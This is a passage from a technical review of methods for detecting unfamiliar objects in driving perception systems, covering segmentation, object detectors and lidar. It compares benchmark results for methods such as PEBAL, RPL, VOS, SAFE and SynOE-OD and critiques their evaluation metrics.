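COCO also contains cars and people, so researchers must first remove every image that shows a Cityscapes class. Tian and colleagues used 297 COCO images, while a later method used 46,751. Other researchers take the objects from ADE20K, another dataset with outlined objects.

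### PEBAL, step by step

PEBAL, a method from Tian and colleagues, starts from a trained segmentation network and adds a twentieth class, "unknown". Its loss sums three terms over all pixels.

The first part lets the network abstain at a price:

abstention loss = −log( p(correct class) + p(unknown) / a ), where a = E²

The paper writes this formula with the symbol for logits, but it only makes sense with probabilities, since logits can be negative. Suppose a patch of tarmac gets 0.6 for "road" and 0.3 for "unknown". If its energy is −12, a is 144 and the loss is about 0.51. If its energy is −3, a is 9 and the loss is about 0.46. Probability placed on "unknown" therefore barely reduces the loss at a pixel that looks familiar, and reduces it a little more at one that doesn't. Earlier abstention methods used the same value of a for every pixel. On pasted pixels, "unknown" is the correct class.

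Squaring the energy works only because the energies here stay negative. An energy of +5 would give the same penalty as −5, although it should indicate a much less familiar pixel.

The second part is the pair of squared penalties from energy fine-tuning, weighted by 0.1. The margins are −12 for street pixels and −6 for pasted ones. A pixel with an energy of −9 gets a penalty of 9 in both cases, and training pushes its energy down if it belongs to the street and up if it belongs to a pasted object.

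The third part is a small correction for neighbouring pixels:

0.0005 × |E − E of the neighbours| + 0.000003 × |E|

The first term makes the map smoother. Tian and colleagues say the second keeps anomalies sparse, which is odd because shrinking a negative energy towards zero makes a pixel look more anomalous. This probably matters little because the second term's weight is so small.

After training, the detector ignores the "unknown" class and scores each pixel by its energy over the 19 known classes, but training with the extra class still seems to have helped. On the test images of LostAndFound, which are real photographs of small obstacles, training with the energy penalties alone gave a false-alarm rate of 8.92% when the threshold caught 95% of obstacle pixels. Abstention with a fixed penalty gave 3.81%, combining the two gave 1.19%, and using all three parts gave 0.81%.

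PEBAL retrains only the last block of the network. Tian and colleagues report that mean intersection over union, a measure of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, falls by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Others later measured a drop of 1.27 points. PEBAL takes 0.55 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, which would be too slow for a camera taking ten frames a second.

*Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) presents RPL, which avoids the loss of accuracy by freezing the segmentation network. (This is not the Liu who led the energy paper.) A side block computes a correction from the frozen network's intermediate features, and the last layer then runs again on the corrected features. The car takes its classes from the first run and its energies from the second.

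On street pixels, the side block learns to reproduce the frozen network's predictions. On pasted pixels, the loss is max(−E, 0), which pushes the energy up to zero and needs no margins. Another loss pulls the features of unknown pixels together and pushes them away from those of street pixels. This loss also uses the original COCO photographs, so the unknown objects appear in settings other than Cityscapes streets.

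### Two benchmarks

Fishyscapes has two fixed test sets. Blum and colleagues made *Static* by pasting objects such as cows, sofas and boats into Cityscapes validation scenes. They adjusted the objects to match the street photographs and added artificial fog to some scenes. *Static* has 30 public and 1,000 hidden images. *Lost & Found* has 100 public and 275 hidden images from the LostAndFound collection, with new labels for every pixel. These are real photographs, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes but mostly on small residential streets and in industrial areas and car parks. For a third set, *Web*, the researchers paste in new objects from the internet every few months so that nobody can tune a detector to it.

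*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) used only real images and added more variety. Its anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, with 26 kinds of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 photographs with 31 kinds of object on the road ahead, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and only the road area is scored. Both benchmarks label pixels "unknown", "not unknown" or "void", and void pixels are not scored.

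Both report average precision (AP), which is essentially the AUPR, with unknown pixels as the positive class. These make up about 0.3% of the scored pixels in the public Lost & Found images, so a random score would have an AP of about 0.3%. Both also report the percentage of known pixels that are wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown pixels.

### What a pixel rate hides

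At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector wrongly flags about 105,000 of the 2,097,152 pixels in a Cityscapes image. An average object in Lost & Found covers about 2,700 pixels, so the false alarms would cover as much of the image as 38 real objects. The rate does not depend on how these pixels are arranged, but their effect on the car does. Software can filter out single pixels scattered along the kerbs, but one patch of 324 by 324 pixels on the tarmac would make the car brake for nothing.

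The 95% is just as misleading. Unknown objects in the anomaly track range from 122 to 883,319 pixels. If a test set contained one object of the largest size and 100 of the smallest, a detector that found only the largest would catch 98.6% of the unknown pixels and miss 100 of the 101 objects.

Chan and colleagues therefore also count objects, which they treat as connected regions of unknown pixels. For each true region, they divide the number of pixels it shares with the detections by the number that either covers, leaving out detected pixels that fall on another unknown object. If an object has 1,000 pixels and the detector marks 700 of them plus 200 pixels of road beside it, the overlap is 700 / 1,200, or 58%. The object counts as found if the required overlap is 50%, and as missed if it is 75%. A detected region is a false alarm if too small a share of it lies on unknown objects.

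These are results from 2021 at a required overlap of 50%. "Maximised entropy" is Meta-OoD, the method that trains on whole COCO images.

| Track and method | False-alarm rate, pixels | Objects missed | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, softmax confidence | 16.6% | 326 of 388 | 1,503 |
| Obstacles, maximised entropy | 0.8% | 177 of 388 | 158 |
| Anomalies, softmax confidence | 72.0% | 233 of 262 | 714 |
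| Anomalies, maximised entropy | 15.0% | 115 of 262 | 421 |

In the second row, a detector with a pixel false-alarm rate below 1% misses almost half of the obstacles and reports about one false obstacle for every two images. The pixel rates and object counts use different thresholds, so they don't contradict each other. For the object counts, Chan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best balance of pixel errors on the test images themselves, which a car on the road could not do. They also removed very small detections. Without that filter, the second row would have 758 false objects instead of 158.

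An object can count as missed here even when the detector found part of it but outlined it badly, and that partial detection might still be enough to make a car brake. But Chan and colleagues also counted objects on which the detector marked no pixels, and these included many of the small ones.

### From the first baselines to 2026

The next table gives average precision, then the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels. RoadAnomaly is an older set of 60 web photographs that partly overlaps with the anomaly track. RbA and Mask2Anomaly, both from 2023, build on networks that predict whole regions instead of separate pixels.

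| Method | Lost & Found | Static | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.6% / 40.6% | 19.1% / 24.0% | 15.7% / 71.4% |
| Energy, no retraining | 16.1% / 41.8% | 41.7% / 17.8% | 19.5% / 70.2% |
| PEBAL (2021) | 58.8% / 4.8% | 92.1% / 1.5% | 45.1% / 44.6% |
| RPL (2022) | 70.6% / 2.5% | 92.5% / 0.9% | 71.6% / 17.7% |
| RbA with outlier exposure (2023) | 70.8% / 6.3% | 75.5% / 3.5% | 85.4% / 6.9% |
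| Mask2Anomaly (2023) | 69.4% / 9.5% | 95.2% / 0.8% | 79.7% / 13.5% |
| Road polygon and CLIP (2026) | 75.0% / 11.2% | 65.4% / 31.6% | 75.6% / 28.9% |

Plain energy has higher average precision than softmax confidence on all three datasets, but its false-alarm rate on real photographs is no better. The large gains came with training on pasted outliers. No method is best on every measure and dataset, and the method with the highest average precision on Lost & Found has more than four times RPL's false-alarm rate. The methods also use different segmentation networks, so some of the later progress may come from the network rather than the detector. The datasets are small and public, so developers could look at them. On the hidden Lost & Found images, RPL had an average precision of 54.0% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, which still means roughly 39,000 wrongly flagged pixels per image.

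The method in the last row comes from *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) and needs no retraining or outliers. Its segmentation network, Mask2Former, uses 100 "queries", each of which proposes one region and its class. One query reliably outlines the road. The method fills in that outline and treats any hole in the road region as a possible object.

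It then cuts out each hole and passes it to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, which compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". The method dismisses the crop if any of the 19 known classes gets a confidence above 0.8, and otherwise marks the region as unknown. Outside the holes, it uses an older score based on how confidently the queries account for each pixel.

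This method detects small objects on tarmac well. It depends on outlier data more than it appears to, because CLIP's 400 million training images presumably include most kinds of objects that fall off lorries. The method also refers to particular queries by number, such as the twentieth for the road. Retraining could well change what those queries represent, so engineers would have to identify the right ones again each time.

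*Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) combines energy with a score based on features. The method finds the main directions in which the features of familiar pixels vary. For a new pixel, it subtracts the average feature vector and measures what share of the remaining length lies along those directions. If the remaining vector has length 5 and its part along those directions has length 4, the score is 0.8. An unknown object may have a lower score. Its features may also lie along the same directions but produce unusual logits, which energy is meant to catch. The method puts both scores on a common scale using only familiar images, then weights the feature score by 0.6 and the energy by 0.4.

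On miniMUAD, a small version of the MUAD driving dataset, the pixel AUROCs were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of several networks | 0.8124 |
| Energy alone | 0.8171 |
| Feature score alone | 0.8280 |
| Hybrid | 0.8539 |

The hybrid needs only one pass through one network, while the ensemble needs several networks. But the ensemble raised fewer false alarms when the threshold was set to catch 98% of unknown pixels, and a safety gate might well need a threshold that strict. Zhang, Huang and Cao suspect that some difficult but ordinary pixels get energy scores that strongly suggest an unknown object. They also chose miniMUAD to limit the effect of severe weather and lighting, so the 0.8539 was measured in fairly mild conditions.

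### New roads, rain and night

Bevandić and colleagues gave an early example of how strongly changed conditions can affect a detector. Their network had a second output that estimated the probability that each pixel was an outlier. They trained it with each of three sets of street images, using pasted ImageNet pictures as outliers, and tested it on WildDash, a deliberately varied collection of driving scenes from many countries.

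| Street images used in training | AP, WildDash against unrelated scenes | AP, animals pasted into WildDash | Segmentation overlap on WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 66.6% | 13.9% | 11.1% |
| Vistas | 99.3% | 46.8% | 47.2% |
| Both | 99.3% | 53.7% | 47.8% |

Guessing would score about 50% in the first column. In Bevandić and colleagues' example images, the network trained only on Cityscapes marked every WildDash pixel as an outlier, including plain road. Vistas has more variety in cameras, weather and time of day, and adding that variety to the training data removed most of the problem.

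The failure was therefore one of false alarms. However, the last column shows that the Cityscapes network's segmentation was nearly useless on these roads, so most of the pixels it flagged would have had the wrong class anyway. Guérin and colleagues judge a monitor by the errors it stops, so they could count most of those alarms as correct. The alarms still wouldn't help engineers find a cow on the road, because the cow's scores are no more anomalous than the tarmac's.

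Some of these failures remained when Bevandić and colleagues trained a version on broader data, from Vistas, Cityscapes and part of WildDash. It still tended to mark every pixel as an outlier in badly overexposed or distorted images. It also missed some objects and couldn't accurately locate birds on the road.

Energy-based detectors have also performed worse when moved from city to rural scenes. On the hidden test sets, PEBAL's false-alarm rate was 7.6% on Lost & Found, which shares its camera setup with Cityscapes, and 40.8% on the anomaly track, whose photographs come from all over the world. Between the same two sets, Meta-OoD's rate fell from 35.1% to 15.0%, while RPL's rose from 2.3% to 11.7%. In the rural scenes that Liu, Ding and colleagues show, PEBAL flags large areas of ordinary ground and in one case misses the unknown object.

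These rates can't separate false alarms from misses. On each benchmark, the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels in that test set, so an object that has become harder to detect shows up as extra false alarms. A car would keep the threshold its engineers set on familiar streets. At that threshold, a shift in conditions can cause false alarms by raising the energy of gravel, or a miss by lowering the energy of a fallen branch. Engineers would need to report the rates of both errors at a fixed threshold.

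Road surfaces alone can cause false alarms. One detector in the SegmentMeIfYouCan tests, which modelled the density of features from Cityscapes, had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% on the LostAndFound streets. On the obstacle track, which includes bricks, gravel and cracked asphalt, the rate was 46.4%, and the detector reported about 11,000 false objects in 327 images. Chan and colleagues name cracks, leaves and wet or gravel surfaces as likely triggers. Not every detector has this problem. Maximised entropy had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% on the LostAndFound streets and 0.8% on the obstacle track.

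There is less evidence about weather. Chan and colleagues photographed another 85 scenes at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their main results because they differ so much from the training data. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing methods, but drivers would most want help in these conditions.

Two later benchmarks directly test how weather affects detectors, and they suggest effects of different sizes. *ClimaOoD* (2025) adds unknown objects to synthetic street scenes in clear and bad weather. All four detectors it tested did worse in bad weather, but RPL's AUROC on city streets fell only from 98.1% to 97.8%. The largest losses were in tunnels and at night, where average precision fell by three to five points. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) covers rain, night, frost, fog, blizzard, sandstorm and clear weather, and reports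 that Mask2Anomaly performed much worse in rain and low light.

Even the small fall in AUROC, from 98.1% to 97.8%, affects thousands of pixels. On average, the share of ordinary pixels with a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen unknown pixel rises from 1.9% to 2.2%, which adds about 6,000 pixels in an image the size of a Cityscapes photograph. Synthetic rain may also be easier to handle than real rain, which leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the road.

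### Novelty or the traces of pasting

Besides being an unfamiliar object, a sofa pasted into a street image has a cut edge, has the noise and sharpness of another camera, and is lit from the wrong side. As with the resizing traces in image classifiers, a network could learn these cues instead of novelty. Blum and colleagues included real photographs in Fishyscapes partly to expose detectors that rely on them.

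Pasting clearly changes what a network learns. Average precision on animals pasted into street scenes was 2.9% when Bevandić and colleagues trained with whole ImageNet pictures as outliers, and 46.0% when they trained with pasted pictures. They argue that a network must see borders between known and unknown things before it can locate the unknown ones. That is plausible, but the test animals were pasted too, so learning to detect traces of pasting would also have raised the score.

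Comparing pasted test objects with real ones is more informative. These are false-alarm rates on the hidden Fishyscapes images:

| Method | Outliers in training | Pasted objects (Static) | Real objects (Lost & Found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| Outlier output of Bevandić and colleagues | Pasted ImageNet pictures | 0.3% | 19.0% |
| PEBAL | Pasted COCO objects | 1.7% | 7.6% |
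| RPL | Pasted COCO objects | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Maximised entropy | Whole COCO images | 8.6% | 35.1% |

PEBAL and RPL raise over four times as many false alarms with real objects as with pasted ones. Most of this gap probably comes from the test sets, since the real objects are small and the streets are different. Learning to recognise traces of pasting is a less likely explanation, because maximised entropy has almost the same ratio and never trained on pasted objects. The outlier output of Bevandić and colleagues, however, has a false-alarm rate about 65 times higher with real objects, and some of that may well come from learning to recognise pasting.

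Two results from Tian and colleagues also suggest that PEBAL learns more than traces of pasting. With a smaller segmentation network, its false-alarm rate on the public images was 6.8% for pasted objects and 6.5% for real ones. They also trained PEBAL with objects from a single randomly chosen COCO class, which could be clocks or dining tables. Average precision on real objects was still 53.6%, against 57.9% with three quarters of the classes. A network that had learned to recognize only clocks, or only cut edges, shouldn't find a real crate on a road, so PEBAL seems to learn something more general about what doesn't belong there.

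A more direct test would be to cut a car out of one Cityscapes photograph and paste it into another. The car is a known object with traces of pasting, so a detector that responds to novelty should accept it, while one that responds to pasting should flag it. Engineers could also add such cars to the training images, labeled as ordinary cars, so that traces of pasting would no longer indicate an unknown object.

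## Unfamiliar and missed objects in object detectors

A segmentation network computes an energy score for every pixel, so a fallen mattress always has a score, even if it is misleading. An object detector draws boxes around the objects it recognises, labels each with a class, and outputs nothing about the rest of the image, so if the mattress gets no box, it has no score.

### How a detector loses an object

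A detector typically starts with about 1,000 candidate boxes and computes a confidence for each. It discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, and many detectors also remove boxes that overlap one with higher confidence. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best results on the known classes.

Training also makes unknown objects more likely to be missed, because the detector learns to treat everything without a label as background. If a few training images contain unlabeled mattresses, the detector learns to ignore mattresses.

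For each box that survives, the car can compute an energy from the logits, as it would for a whole image. The share of unknown objects it flags is therefore

share that get a box × share of those boxes that the score flags

Suppose 20% of unknown objects get a box and the energy score flags 90% of those boxes. The miss rate would be 10% if measured only over boxes, but 82% over all unknown objects. Even if the score flagged every box, 80% of the objects would remain undetected, and the car might treat the space they occupy as empty road.

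### Virtual outliers

Energy fine-tuning needs outlier images. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoided collecting any by using virtual outlier synthesis (*VOS*), which makes outliers from the detector's own features.

During training, VOS takes the feature vector of each labelled object from the layer just before the logits. It computes the average vector μ for each class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how the features vary around those averages. This gives each class a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The density of a vector v under a class is proportional to

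exp(−½ × (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

VOS draws random vectors from each Gaussian and keeps only those with a density below a small cutoff. With two features and a cutoff set at the density three standard deviations from the average, it would keep about 1.1% of the draws, which form a thin ring around the class. A vector on the ring around "car" represents something barely plausible as a car.

The last layer turns these vectors into logits, and VOS computes an energy from them. The formula is the usual one, except that each class has a learned weight, because some classes are much more common than others in driving data. A small network φ then converts the energy into a probability:

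probability that the object is familiar = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

Training raises this probability for real objects and lowers it for virtual outliers. If φ left the energy unchanged, energies of −2 and 2 would give probabilities of 88% and 12%. This loss has no margins to tune, unlike energy fine-tuning, but engineers must still choose the density cutoff and the weight of the new loss term.

Virtual outliers are made from the detector's features, so they miss the same differences between objects that those features miss. If the features barely respond to antlers, a moose's features may fall in the middle of a known class, where VOS puts no outliers. The outliers also affect only how the detector scores a box, so they don't train it to propose boxes around unknown objects.

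Du and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on the driving images of BDD100K and tested it on unfamiliar images from COCO and OpenImages, two collections of everyday photographs. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the boxes on driving images, the plain energy score accepted 60.1% of the boxes on COCO images and 55.0% of those on OpenImages. Their method, VOS, reduced these miss rates to 44.3% and 35.5% without lowering accuracy on the known classes. These were strong results in 2022, but later methods have much lower miss rates on the same benchmark.

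### Reading earlier layers

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small separate network to score its boxes. For each box, SAFE uses the matching region from four layers of the backbone, the part of the detector that turns the image into features.

All four layers have a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between images. They also rescale their values using averages from the training data, which can produce abnormally large values for unfamiliar inputs.

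SAFE trains its small network on ordinary objects and on copies of them with slightly altered pixels. To make the copies, it shifts each pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases the detector's loss. These copies serve as outliers, so the method needs no real outliers.

It is surprising that this works, since Hendrycks and colleagues had found that noisy images make poor outliers for a classifier. Perhaps it helps that SAFE's small network can't change the features it reads. SAFE still accepted some unknown objects that resembled known ones, such as an aeroplane that the detector had labelled a truck.

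Lee, Park and Kang (2026) reran these methods in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* and added their own, PLUM. The table shows miss rates for detectors trained on BDD100K, with 95% of in-distribution detections kept. It lists the rates that Du and colleagues or Wilson and colleagues reported, followed by those from the rerun.

| Method | Boxes on COCO images | Boxes on OpenImages |
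|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.9% / 80.8% | 79.0% / 79.0% |
| Energy | 60.1% / 60.0% | 55.0% / 56.0% |
| VOS | 44.3% / 45.9% | 35.5% / 37.0% |
| SAFE | 32.6% / 23.9% | 16.0% / 14.0% |
| PLUM | not tested / 24.4% | not tested / 13.9% |

SAFE's miss rate on COCO images was almost nine points lower in the rerun than in the five original runs, which had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Small differences between methods on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

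PLUM applies the Mahalanobis score to each box. Like SAFE, it uses features from the backbone, and its performance depends heavily on the choice of layer. For a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, its average AUROC was 93.0% with the last backbone layer and 65.0% with the layer just before the logits.

This partly supports the argument of Li, Lu and colleagues that nothing in training on known classes makes a network keep the information that distinguishes unknown ones. The late layers seem to lose that information, but earlier layers of the same detector still contain much of it.

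### False alarms by box size

Lee and colleagues also found that false alarms depend on a box's size and whether it touches the edge of the image. On BDD100K, a distance score with one threshold for every box flagged 5% of familiar boxes overall, but almost none in some groups and 36.6% in another. A system that discards flagged boxes could therefore have a low average false alarm rate and still lose about a third of one kind of familiar detection, such as small, distant objects.

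Scores that vary with object size also make unknown objects harder to detect. Suppose familiar small boxes have an average distance of 10 and familiar large ones an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If unknown objects lie 2 units farther out in each group, the AUROC within either group is 92%. But an unknown large object, at about 2, appears far more familiar than a familiar small one, at about 10. Half of all comparisons between unknown and familiar objects involve different sizes, and those are no better than chance overall, so the overall AUROC falls to 71%.

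PLUM therefore ranks each box only against familiar boxes of similar size and with the same edge contact. If a new familiar box is equally likely to take any place in that ranking, flagging the most suspicious 5% gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% in every group. On ordinary BDD100K images, the measured rates were between 2.6% and 5.8%. The assumption would fail in fog, because the reference boxes would no longer resemble the ones the car's detector produces. The guarantee also does not limit misses.

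### What the shared benchmark leaves out

VOS, SAFE and PLUM all use the benchmark that Du and colleagues created, and Montoya and colleagues found serious faults in it. Du and colleagues had checked the unfamiliar images by hand for known classes, but some still showed people or dining tables. As with the contaminated ImageNet test sets, a detector could score lower for correctly recognising a person.

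The benchmark also ignores images without boxes. The ordinary BDD100K detector produced no box above the threshold on 59% of the OpenImages pictures and 45% of the COCO ones. With VOS, the figures were 54% and 40%. With the ordinary detector, even a perfect out-of-distribution score could flag at most 41% of the OpenImages pictures. The reported miss rates do not reflect this limit.

When a detector does draw a box in an unfamiliar image, the box may not contain the unknown object. In one example, the detector misses some camels and reports a car that isn't there. The benchmark counts flagging the false car as a success, even though nothing has detected the camels.

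Montoya and colleagues removed the images containing known classes and compared the flagged boxes with labelled unknown objects. For detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, the scores found about 14% of unknown objects that resemble known ones, such as zebras for a detector that knows horses. For detectors trained on driving images, methods such as the energy score found about 3%, and methods that use internal features found about 9%. These figures are approximate because they are averages over several detectors and some unknown objects in the images have no label.

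The detectors found near objects, which resemble the known classes, more easily than far ones, which don't. This is the opposite of the usual result for classifiers. An object that resembles a horse is more likely to get a box, though the detector is also more likely to label it a horse. Lowering the confidence threshold would put boxes around more unknown objects, but it would also produce more false boxes.

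Using images from different collections creates another problem, because a score can reflect the style of the photograph instead of the object. Lee and colleagues tested this by placing boxes on empty background. PLUM separated the background of PASCAL-VOC images from that of OpenImages with an AUROC of 73.5%, when it should have been 50%. For the driving images, the AUROC stayed within six points of 50%. They also cite an earlier analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the familiar and unfamiliar objects both came from COCO.

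### Teaching a detector to draw the box

The most direct way to detect unknown objects is to train the detector to put boxes around them. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, published in March 2026, does this with a method named SynOE-OD. The method adds one class for unknown objects, and the detector learns to find and label them the same way it learns to find and label cars.

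The team used ChatGPT to list 90 classes of object that would be unusual in a street. They then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to insert objects from the list into street photographs, either in place of an existing object or on an empty patch of road.

The generator doesn't always follow instructions. Asked to replace a car with a penguin, it may paint another car, and training would then teach the detector that cars are unknown objects. The team therefore checked each result with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes:

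- If it found the requested object, the team used its tighter box as the label.
- If it found the original class, they restored the original picture and label.
- If it found nothing, they removed the box.

This check found 1,307 repainted cars. Restoring them raised average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. The final training set had 10,702 images, with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 synthetic unknown ones.

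The main test was OoDIS, a benchmark that scores whole objects instead of individual pixels in street scenes. The table gives average precision, averaged over minimum box overlaps from 50% to 95%.

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO with several prompts, no outlier training | 48.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| SynOE-OD on DINO-DETR, an ordinary detector | 48.8% | 26.9% | 35.3% |
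| SynOE-OD on Grounding DINO | 55.6% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

Grounding DINO found obstacles well on RoadObstacle even before it was trained with synthetic outliers, presumably because its original training covered a much wider range of objects. Training with synthetic outliers improved it on all three sets and made the ordinary detector at least as good as Grounding DINO without that training.

The team also counted how many unknown objects were found by SynOE-OD, VOS and an ordinary detector, treating every box from the ordinary detector as a report of an unknown object. Each cell shows the number of unknown objects found, followed by the number of false boxes.

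| Test set | Unknown objects | Ordinary detector | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 16 / 17 | 474 / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 291 / 2,359 | 419 / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 334 / 921 | 1,245 / 2,565 |

On RoadObstacle, VOS found 2.9% of the objects and SynOE-OD found 85.2%. This is strong evidence that failing to propose boxes is a bigger problem for VOS than scoring them badly. SynOE-OD's false boxes would still be a problem for a car, since half of its boxes on RoadObstacle and two thirds on LostAndFound were false.

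The objects in RoadObstacle are real, so the high detection rate there can't come from recognising traces of the image generator. The method also didn't depend on having the test objects in its vocabulary. Removing 20 classes that appear in the test sets lowered the ordinary detector's average precision on RoadObstacle from 48.7% to 47.2%, and removing 20 other classes lowered it to 48.3%.

The main drawback was lower accuracy on known classes, which fell from 40.8% to 38.8%. Most of the loss was on rare classes that the generator often painted over, such as bicycles (down 3.5 points) and trailers (down 3.2 points). In a separate comparison, using a quarter of the synthetic outliers gave most of the benefit with a loss of only 0.4 points.

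### Predicting a missed person

A detector can miss even a familiar object, such as a person half hidden behind a van. The car needs a warning that the detector may have missed someone, but an energy score on the boxes the detector did output can't provide it.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor, KGFP, that works on whole images. Like out-of-model-scope detection, it predicts the detector's errors rather than whether the image is unfamiliar. They ran the YOLOv8 detector on COCO photographs of people and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person.

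KGFP compares YOLOv8's internal features with features of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network (not the detector Grounding DINO). It converts each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. With its final threshold, KGFP accepts an image only if the angle is below about 32 degrees. Two random 64-number vectors are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so KGFP should tend to reject images that neither network handles well.

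Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of safe images, then measured the share of people YOLOv8 detected in the images the monitor accepted. The changed images included cartoons, sketches, paintings, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

| Monitor | Ordinary COCO images | Bad weather | All changed images, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
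| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

KNN and ViM, two OOD scores based on YOLOv8's features, barely helped on ordinary images. This makes sense because most of the missed people were in photographs like those used for training. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test energy scores.

KGFP also had the advantage of training on labelled failures, which the OOD scores did not use. A variant that used the same labels but replaced the angle with a small network scored 83.7%, so the angle contributed little. A monitor trained on the labels with only DINO's features reached 69.1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining failure labels with the features of both networks.

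KGFP reduced the share of people missed in accepted images by 57% on ordinary photographs but by only about 7% on average across changed images. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both, which contradicts its own results.

The 84.5% is also hard to interpret alone, because a monitor can raise this figure by rejecting images of crowds. For example, a detector might find 81 of the 90 people in 90 single-person images, and 50 of the 100 people in 10 images of ten people each. Without a monitor, it finds 69% of the people. If a monitor rejects the crowded images, the figure rises to 90%, but the detector hasn't found any more people. The car would have to slow down or use another sensor whenever it met a crowd.

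COCO's test images have four people on average, and one missed person makes an image unsafe, so a good monitor may have to reject a large share of all images. A 5% limit on false alarms does not prevent this because it applies only to safe images. Before using such a monitor, engineers would need to know what share of all images it rejects on their own roads.

### When the input is a point cloud

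Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a set of 3D positions. A segmentation network can give each point a class and an energy score, so an unknown object gets a score as long as the laser hits it. However, a distant object may produce only a few points in a scan that can contain a huge number from roads and buildings.

Pasting in objects from other data works for camera images but works poorly for lidar scans. The spacing between lidar points depends on their distance from the sensor, so an object scanned at 10 metres has the wrong spacing when pasted at 40. A real object also blocks the laser and leaves a gap in the scan behind it. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore creates outliers from road points in the scan.

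The Point Raise method picks a small patch of road, pulls its far side towards the sensor and lifts its points by random heights. With the preferred setting, if the patch stretches from 10 to 11 metres away, its farthest points move to about 10.5 metres. This produces a compact bump with roughly the right density of points.

They also changed the energy score. The network has an extra "unknown" logit for each known class, and the score is

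relative energy = log( sum of exp(unknown logits) / sum of exp(known logits) )

Adding the same number to every logit changes ordinary energy, which is part of why it is hard to interpret, but leaves relative energy unchanged. Training pushes relative energy down for ordinary points and up for raised points. Each raised point counts 100 times as much because there are so few.

The tests used STU, a set of driving scans with real hazards such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous points in STU's validation scans, the false-alarm rate was 20.7% for energy fine-tuning, 25.1% for the VOS loss and 9.6% for relative energy, all with the same synthetic outliers.

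The same group improved on this with *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The new method raises road points in smooth random shapes and learns to adjust each point's score according to the pattern of its logits, which helps with rare classes. These are the results on the hidden test scans:

| Measure | Relative energy (2025) | Neural distribution prior (2026) |
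|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, 95% of anomalous points caught | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Average precision, points | 10.2% | 61.3% |
| Unknown objects found | 34.0% | 25.6% |

Average precision for points rose sixfold, but the newer method found fewer whole objects. Both methods form objects by grouping neighbouring suspicious points, and a group counts only if it overlaps the true object well enough. However, the published scores imply that about 40% of the newer method's groups matched a real unknown object, compared with about 7% for the 2025 method.

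The choice of outliers again made a large difference. Driving datasets contain points that belong to none of the training classes, many of them from rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. Treating these points as definite outliers alongside the raised road points gave an average precision of 11.0% on the validation scans. Leaving out the points from outside the training classes gave 67.1%, and including them with a weaker "probably unknown" label gave 74.2%.

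## Three monitors on a runway detector

Most of the tests so far covered one monitor at a time, but an aircraft or car would probably use several. Dario and colleagues placed three monitors in series around a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A vision-based landing system would calculate the aircraft's position from the runway's location in the image, so a misplaced box could make that position wrong.

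The experiment didn't include an energy score, but it is still relevant because one of the monitors uses the network's logits, the numbers from which energy is computed, and another uses only the image.

### The detector and its checks

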